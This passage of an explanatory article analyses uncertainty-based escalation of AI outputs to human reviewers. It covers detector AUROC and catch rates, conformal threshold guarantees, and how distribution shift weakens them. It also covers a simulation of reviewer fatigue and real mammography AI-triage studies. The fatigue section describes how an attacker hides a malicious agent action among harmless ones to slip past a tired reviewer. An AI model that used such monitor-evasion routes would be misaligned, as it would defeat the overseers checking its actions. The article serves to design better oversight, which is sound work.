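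The epistemic score succeeded because the number of existing labels varied. The judge's predictions were worth about five labels on nearly every pair, so a pair with no labels had about five labels' worth of evidence and a pair with ten had about fifteen. If the evidence is split in the same proportions for both pairs, their entropy is equal, but in Lail's model one more label is worth about seven times as much for the first pair. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels used the same information, and the two methods' results differed by 0.7 units, well within the margin of error.

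The result supports using the split to decide which items to have labeled. It doesn't show that the score can find items that are unfamiliar to the judge, since the judge was about equally unfamiliar with them all. Lail varied the judge's information in a separate test with 500 artificial dice. In that test, the epistemic score had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the true error and only 0.08 with the true spread of outcomes. But the total score's correlation with the error was almost as high, at 0.57, and the method had access to how informative each die's description was.

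### Ten thousand cases

Suppose a model handles 10,000 cases and makes 100 serious errors. An overseer sets a threshold that flags 10% of the other 9,900 cases, which gives 990 false alarms. If the scores of errors and non-errors follow bell curves of equal width, the share of errors caught is

$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}) - 1.28\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and 1.28 is the threshold, in standard deviations above the average non-error. The table compares two AUROCs, roughly what semantic entropy reached at its best on questions with one right answer and what it typically reached on questions with several.

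| | AUROC 0.90 | AUROC 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 70 | 16 |
| Errors missed | 30 | 84 |
| False alarms | 990 | 990 |
| Reviews per error caught | 15 | 63 |
| Errors that the same number of random reviews would catch | 11 | 10 |

With the weaker detector, the overseer reads about a thousand cases to find six more errors than random checking would. Lowering that detector's threshold until it caught 70 errors would produce about 5,900 false alarms. By Chow's reasoning, and assuming the overseer corrects every error, the reviews are worthwhile if missing an error is worse than doing 15 reviews for the better detector, or 63 for the weaker one.

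Real reviewers also miss errors and overturn right answers. Suppose they correct 80% of the flagged errors but introduce a serious mistake in 1% of the false alarms. The better detector then prevents about 46 errors overall and the weaker one about 3. If reviewers introduce mistakes in 2% of the false alarms, the weaker detector leads to more errors than it prevents.

Rescaling the scores to match observed error rates doesn't usually change these counts, because it keeps the cases in the same order. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) finds that this kind of rescaling does little to bring a classifier closer to ideal deferral, while methods that reorder the cases can help. It also identifies changes in the data as a separate source of loss.

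### What a threshold guarantee covers

*Conformal prediction* methods use past cases to choose a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong, but it requires past and future cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

Suppose an overseer wants to catch at least 90% of errors and has the scores of 99 past errors. A new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. If the threshold is the tenth-lowest past score, the new error falls below it only if it takes one of the ten lowest places, which has a 10% chance. Sending every case that scores at or above the threshold to a person therefore catches at least 90% of errors on average, however the scores are distributed.

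The guarantee doesn't make a poor score more informative. In the 10,000-case example, catching 90% of errors would produce about 2,950 false alarms with an AUROC of 0.90 and about 8,300 with an AUROC of 0.58. The guarantee also holds only on average across all cases, not for each kind of case. A trigger that catches 95% of errors on a common type of scan and 45% on a rare type still catches 90% overall if one error in ten comes from the rare type.

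Other methods limit the error rate among the cases the system keeps. For example, if a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen cases below a fixed threshold and finds no errors, the overseer can be 95% confident that the error rate below that threshold is under 1%. This guarantee also holds only if future cases resemble the 300.

When the data change, a new error is no longer equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. Suppose a new scanner makes the model more confident in its mistakes, lowering the scores of errors by one standard deviation. If those scores follow a bell curve, the threshold that caught 90% of errors now catches 61%. The trigger flags fewer cases, so the overseer may think the model has improved.

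An overseer can restore the guarantee by recalibrating on labelled cases from the new scanner. If only the mix of inputs has changed, giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones can also work, but the overseer must know how the mix has changed. Neither remedy is available for the first case of a new kind, when an overseer would most want a warning.

### When reviewers tire

The calculations so far assume that reviewers are as careful with the thousandth case as with the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) modelled what happens if they aren't. The study used 125 actions a coding agent might take, such as deleting files or deploying software. Turan labelled 83 dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A language model gave each action a risk score, and actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer.

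The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews $\ell$ reaches a capacity $L$. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points per review, down to a floor of 20%:

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\ell - L)\big).$$

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
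| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, escalating everything is less safe than escalating about two thirds of the actions. An attacker can exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. When the reviewer's capacity is 25, a trigger that escalates 88% of routine actions lets the attack through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions, while one that escalates 26% blocks it every time until there are about 100 harmless actions.

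These results come from a simulation. As Turan says, the harm from too much escalation follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The simulated reviewer also never recovers during a session, so breaks would make no difference in the simulation. Two thirds of the test actions were dangerous, far more than most overseers would see. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) trains a deferral policy that accounts for tiredness, but it also uses simulated reviewers, whose answers flip more often as they tire.

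There is little evidence from real work on how attention declines during monitoring. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counted 608 indexed studies of this decline, only four of which took place in real working conditions. One found a decline after 30 minutes among radar operators searching for submarines and after 45 minutes among those searching for aircraft, but gave few details of its methods. Another found no decline among 16 radar operators.

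Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, examined the records of seven readers and more than 170,000 cases. Readers recalled women for further tests 2.3% more often in the first ten cases after a break of at least an hour than in the next ten. Their behaviour changed within a session, but their accuracy may not have fallen, since a lower recall rate can mean fewer false alarms. *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance* cites studies in which reading mammograms in uninterrupted batches lowered the recall rate without affecting cancer detection. This evidence doesn't establish the steep decline in Turan's model or rule out a decline under heavier workloads.

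### Radiologists working with AI triage

The largest studies of real people working with a trigger come from breast screening. In Germany, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The AI system tagged examinations that it rated very likely to be normal. It also had a safety net that prompted radiologists to look again when they had judged an examination normal but the system had rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists still read every examination.

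Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women with AI support. The safety net appeared 2,233 times and led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one for every eleven alerts. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal in the AI group. A hospital that left those examinations unread would have missed these cancers, though Eisemann and colleagues estimate that its detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI.

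The study wasn't randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the system, and they used it more often for examinations tagged as normal. The researchers adjusted for this statistically. More than half of the additional cancers were *in situ*, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and the increase in invasive cancers alone was not statistically significant.

A Swedish trial did assign women at random. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results for 105,934 women. In the AI group, the system scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Examinations scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

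| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last row is the main safety measure, because it includes cancers that screening missed. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse on this measure, but it did not show that AI support reduced these cancers. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

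The Swedish trial used the estimated risk of cancer, not entropy, to decide which examinations two radiologists should read. If the system was almost certain that an examination showed cancer, entropy would be low, but two radiologists would still read it. This makes sense when missing a cancer is far worse than doing a second reading. The system also helped radiologists find suspicious areas, so the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from sending the right examinations to a second reader.
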